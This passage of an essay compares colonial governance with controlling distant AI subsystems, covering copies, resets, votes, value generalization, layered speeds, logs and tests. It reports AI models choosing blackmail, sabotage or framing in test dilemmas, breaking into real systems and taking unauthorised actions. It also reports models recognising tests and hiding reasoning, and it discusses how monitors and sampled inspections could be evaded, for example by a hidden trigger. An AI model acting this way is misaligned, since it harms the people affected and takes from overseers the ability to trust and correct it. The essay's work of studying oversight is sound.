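A copy of the centre running beside the subsystem could answer most questions as soon as it had thought about them. The rest would still have to go to the original, because their answers depend on something it has learned or decided since the copy was made. If N questions arise in the time a reply takes to arrive, and a share u of them need the original, the number left waiting falls from N to uN. If N is 1,000 and the copy can settle 99 per cent of the questions, ten have to wait.

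Governors had written instructions instead, such as the 1853 instruction Douglas relied on, but these can't cover questions their writer did not foresee. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) uses the Bible as an example. Its writers did not record enough of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology. A stored mind would preserve much more, and could be an emulated human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the people whose values it was meant to preserve.

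A local copy could also reduce ignorance of local conditions, which faster mail might not have done. If the minister had had a copy in Victoria, it could have questioned the miners directly.

But a copy starts with only what the centre knew when the copy was made. A copy of Lytton made on 1 July 1858 would not have known that an act providing a government for the mainland would receive royal assent on 2 August. The centre can send newer copies, but bandwidth matters much more for these than for a short question. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up eight terabits. Sending it takes a little over two hours on a gigabit link and about 93 days on a megabit link, which is not much less than Douglas waited for his reply. Sending only the changes, or a written summary of the news, would be quicker, but the local copy might draw a different conclusion from the summary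 than the original drew from the full evidence.

If the centre is a person, nobody can yet copy it. A model trained to predict a supervisor's answers would be an imitation, and someone would have to keep checking it against the supervisor. Even an exact copy may behave differently in a different role. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of nine wrote less safe programs than a single agent, even though every team member ran on the same model as that agent.

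### Stored values, resets and votes

Finnveden and colleagues make a much larger claim about copies. They argue that people could use artificial general intelligence to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and they assume that developers have learned how to give an AI the goals they intend and that the institution can defend itself against everyone else.

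The argument is strongest on storage. If a computer keeps several copies of each piece of data and uses the majority value, random damage does harm only if it hits most of the copies in the same place. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. More efficient error-correcting codes give the same protection with less storage.

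Repetition protects computation too. Several machines carry out each part of a calculation and pass on the most common result. Protecting a calculation of w operations this way takes a number of operations proportional to w log w, so even very long calculations remain practical. The protection depends on errors being independent. A meteor that destroys a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the copies have to be in different places.

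Error correction preserves the stored goals, but as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, a mind can also change its goals while every circuit works perfectly. A subsystem has to learn about its surroundings to be useful, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be, learning might shift them. The concepts in which its goals are expressed may also change. For example, a Mars subsystem's orders to protect "the settlement" would become ambiguous if the settlement split into two hostile towns.

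They propose that for a new kind of problem or a high-stakes decision, the institution start up fresh copies of the original system, which have had no chance to drift. The copies would need to learn the facts of the case, and the order of the arguments might sway them. The institution would therefore brief them in different ways, let some of them advise on how to brief the others, and have them discuss the answer. For routine work, it would reset each system often. Where a task needed long experience, systems with less experience would supervise the one doing it.

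Resets directly address the condition in premise 4 about goals that come to differ. DiLoCo already resets its replicas after every round. But a reset erases useful experience along with any drift. The East India Company captains who knew Asia best were also the most likely to trade for themselves. A captain reset to the day he left London would have been less tempted because he would have had no local contacts to trade with. Finnveden and colleagues add that many of these methods would be seriously wrong if applied to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too.

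They also suggest having many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently and take a majority vote. When there are too many possible answers to vote on, a few systems would make proposals and the majority would approve or reject them.

The arithmetic is the same as for stored data, but independence is much harder to achieve. Suppose each copy gives a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If the copies err independently, a majority of nine is wrong about once in 1,100 votes. If half of the errors come from a flaw that all the copies share, the majority is wrong about 5 per cent of the time, and 9,000 copies would do no better than nine. Today's models do share flaws, as when the nine identical agents all overloaded the same service. Different briefings can make copies disagree about a case, but they can't remove a mistake that came from shared training.

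For institutions with very complex goals, Finnveden and colleagues favour one central source of interpretation, with every other system intending to do what that source wants. If each system kept its own interpretation, the systems could develop slightly different values and come into conflict. But a system that consulted the central source about an unfamiliar situation would have to wait for a reply, as distant governors did. Finnveden and colleagues partly recognise this problem, since they recommend the arrangement only as far as communication allows and name the speed of light between stars as a limit.

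A very cautious institution could go further and keep its systems away from any argument or information that regularly changed their values. It could even halt technological progress so that no new dilemma arose. These measures might work for an institution that already controlled everything around it. But a subsystem exploring a new planet can hardly avoid surprises, because its task is to look for them.

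Finnveden and colleagues conclude that, more likely than not, an institution could in practice eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. A weaker result would be enough for the comparison with empires, because resets and votes only have to keep a subsystem loyal until the centre's next message arrives, not for a million years.

### How well trained values carry over

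A reset restores whatever values the original had, including any that would fail in a situation the developers never tried. Much of the 2026 alignment research is about how well training in one kind of situation carries over to another.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's older models. Their main tests gave the model a fictional dilemma in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Before extra training, Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22 per cent of cases.

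They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data. A much smaller set of quite different examples worked equally well. In these, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice in line with Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This set used 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of similar examples.

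The two approaches differed more in a separate, broader audit. Training on cases like those in the original test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. This matters for a distant subsystem because its developers can't list the dilemmas it will meet. A centre that trained it only on foreseeable cases might get excellent test results but learn little about how it would behave in other cases.

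Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one version, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging for anyone worried that a subsystem will lose its values as it learns. But the later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not test whether the values would survive rewards that conflicted with them. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating.

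In one of the tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model had partly stopped acting as the character that its safety training had shaped. In a system made of many copies of a model, giving each subsystem its own name and role might therefore weaken its values, even if the model's parameters stayed the same.

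Correcting one value from a distance could disturb others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained separate versions of four open models to follow one value each. They measured how each version's choices changed on 66 values, using more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflicted. A developer could not have predicted these side effects well from written descriptions of the values, because the correlation between how similar two descriptions were and how much the values moved together was 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity as they applied each value gave a correlation of 0.45, about half of the highest that such a method could have reached.

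A centre that knows only the wording of a correction can predict almost nothing about what else the correction will change. It can predict more if it can look inside the model, and what it learns from one model may apply to another. The pattern of which values resembled each other had an average correlation of 0.84 across different models and training methods.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on the documents about intended behaviour they had learned from beforehand. If the same is true of subsystems that have learned different things, sending them all the same correction would not make them alike again.

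A model that behaves well in conversation may not behave well when it takes actions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failures of the Claude 4 models to a similar gap, since the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools.

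In December 2026 Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, showed that carefully chosen training can generalize far, which is compatible with Lindsey's account of what often happens. For a subsystem in an untested setting, Lindsey's judgement seems the safer basis for planning.

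Recent incidents support that caution. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions, after a mistake in a test environment left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to lax security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Either fault can arise without a long separation from the centre, and perfect copying would have reproduced both in every copy.

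### Running slowly and dividing work by pace

How quickly a governor made decisions depended largely on events, but an operator can slow a program down while it waits. Premise 3 can then fail even when messages take just as long to arrive.

An AI subsystem can lose little by slowing down. Much work has a deadline, and finishing a report on Monday brings little benefit if nobody needs it until Friday. Slow thinking may also use less energy. In the type of computing Anders Sandberg considered, an operation run at 3 per cent of full speed produces only about a thirtieth as much heat.

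A large system can run at more than one speed by using the layered design that Sandberg described in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, with fast subsystems and slower exchanges between them.

If each layer waits for one answer before making its next decision, and the centre answers instantly, light-speed messages allow about 1.5 million decisions a second across 100 metres and about seven a second between opposite sides of the Earth. With Mars at its farthest, they still allow 32 decisions a day. At the pace of Douglas's mail, London could have settled about three questions a year this way. Slow layers could therefore govern a Mars settlement far more closely than London governed Vancouver Island, while faster layers below them handled pumps and computer networks.

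Somebody has to decide which layer handles each question, and some questions will be assigned to the wrong one. A fast layer might treat selling spare water as routine and sell the reserve that the whole settlement needs in a drought. Layers work best when the fast ones can take only actions that a slower one can still reverse. That restriction limits a subsystem much as waiting does, but only for irreversible decisions.

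Competition is a more serious obstacle to making subsystems wait for permission. Suppose two operators have subsystems on Mars competing for the same ice deposit. If one subsystem waits 45 minutes and the other takes a step every ten seconds, the second can take 270 steps before the first receives its answer. Each operator may therefore tell its own subsystem to go ahead, even if it would prefer that everybody waited.

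Stock exchanges deal with this by halting all trading in a share at once, so nobody loses by being the only one to stop. The same approach could work for AI subsystems if one authority could slow them all down. It would do little for rival companies or countries with no such authority above them. An agreement among subsystems also doesn't slow physical emergencies such as fires.

### Rulers who run faster than the ruled

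The centre could also speed up, which is one reason Hanson expects strong central rulers among emulated people. Another is that rulers could fill sensitive posts with "spurs", copies of themselves that exist for a short task and then retire or end. A governor who was a temporary copy of the minister would have had little time to build up a private business.

Speed would let a manager supervise more people. A manager who can supervise four subordinates working at her own speed might supervise 64 if she ran 16 times faster than they did. With four subordinates per manager, 64 workers need three levels of management, so the fast manager would replace three levels with one. Fewer levels also mean more recent information at the top, as in Van Zandt and Radner's models. The gain would be smaller if coordination problems grew faster than the number of workers.

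A faster centre shortens the reply time only by reducing the time spent on the answer, since the messages still take as long to travel. When Mars is at its nearest, a message takes about six minutes to reach Earth and return, so if a person on Earth spends an hour answering a question from Mars, the reply arrives after 66 minutes. A centre that thinks a thousand times faster would cut this to just over six minutes. Making it a million times faster would save less than four more seconds.

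People's reading and thinking cause most of the delay for today's agents, so a fast AI centre could remove most of it, but only by taking their place. If people are still supposed to govern the whole system, the slow link is then between them and the AI centre, which is now in the distant governor's position.

A fast ruler also does more thinking between messages. At a thousand times human speed, it can do about four days of human thinking in six minutes. If long thought can change a mind's goals, the ruler's goals may have changed by the time a report from Mars arrives, while a slower subsystem is still faithfully carrying out the old orders.

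### Logs, replays and tests

Anyone judging Douglas's motives has only his own letters to go on. The centre could have much better evidence of a program's motives, because it could question saved copies. Hanson expects emulated people to be able to afford a backup of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, and suggests that courts could use old copies to find out what somebody knew and intended. A copy of Douglas saved on 8 May 1858 could have explained his proclamation without knowing that London disapproved of it.

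In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had replayed the scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. No inquiry into a colonial scandal could have put the same official back in the same situation with one fact changed. The result is also a reason for caution about interviewing archived copies, because this model's statements were a poor guide to its behavior.

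The volume of records is not yet much of a problem for communication links. At its standard speed, Claude Opus 5 writes about 1.7 kilobits per second if a token averages four characters, so a one-megabit-per-second link could carry the written output of about 590 such agents. The centre would need roughly 6,000 people reading without a break to keep up with that output, so a shortage of readers would limit it long before bandwidth did. If one agent ran a million times faster, however, each second of its output would take 28 minutes to send over the same link, and the backlog would grow without limit.

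Inspectors can check a random sample of a subsystem's actions instead of reading them all. If they check 1 per cent and can recognise violations, they have a 1 per cent chance of catching a single violation, a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one out of 100, and a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one out of 300. Sampling would probably expose a captain's habit of private trade, but it would miss most one-off acts, which can be as serious as Sir Bartle Frere's decision to start a war.

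Replay can reduce how much data a subsystem has to send to the centre. If the centre has the same model, it needs only the inputs and any random choices to recompute what happened inside the subsystem. The two computers must produce exactly the same results, because over a long run even the slight mismatches between programs that Yang and colleagues described could lead to a different decision.

The centre could also send a copy of itself to inspect a subsystem's full records on Mars and report back one word, "approved" or "rejected". Hanson imagines a similar arrangement, a sealed "safe" in which copies of two people can exchange secrets and only a single bit comes out, showing whether one has convinced the other. Police copies could likewise study private information and report only violations. The centre would have to trust its copy's verdict without seeing the reasons, and that copy would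 run on hardware that the subsystem might control.

Written records are also becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even a complete log of such a model's writing may omit its most important reasoning.

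Finnveden and colleagues hoped that future systems could read one another's minds directly. As a rough estimate, they assumed that a human-level AI could understand 50,000 parameters in 50 days. At that rate, a million copies would need about 500 days to understand a 500-billion-parameter model, and a fast subsystem would have changed a great deal by then. Researchers have since lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more practical problems. Anthropic's team has also shifted towards research with near-term uses, including monitoring models' internal activity.

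Finnveden and colleagues argue that testers at least as capable as the system they are testing could notice and remove any clue that would give the test away, but they concede that a system might misbehave only on inputs the testers can't produce. For example, multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but working back from the product to the primes can be practically impossible, so a disloyal subsystem could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the two primes behind a particular product. The effects of long experience are also hard to test, because simulating a subsystem's whole career could take as much computing as the career itself.

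Current models seem to notice some tests. When the UK institute replayed its scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much their values had improved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. The company uses automated monitoring to review records after the fact and other measures to block actions before they take effect. Only blocking can prevent an irreversible action, and it has to work as fast as the subsystem does.

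### Where each difference stops helping

Each of these abilities weakens one premise, and each has a condition under which it fails.

| What an AI system can do | Premise it weakens | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consult a local copy of the centre | 3 | The answer depends on something the centre has learned or decided since it made the copy |
| Reset a subsystem to its original state | 4 | The work needs experience that a reset would erase |
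| Take a vote among copies | 4 | The copies share the same error |
| Train values to carry over | 4 | The subsystem meets a situation too unlike its training |
| Pause or run slowly | 3 | Events or rivals do not wait |
| Divide decisions into fast and slow layers | 3 | A fast layer makes an irreversible decision that affects the whole system |
| Run the centre faster | 3 | Messages spend most of the reply time travelling |
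| Keep logs, replay them and run tests | 4 | Records outgrow the links or the readers, or the subsystem can recognise a test |
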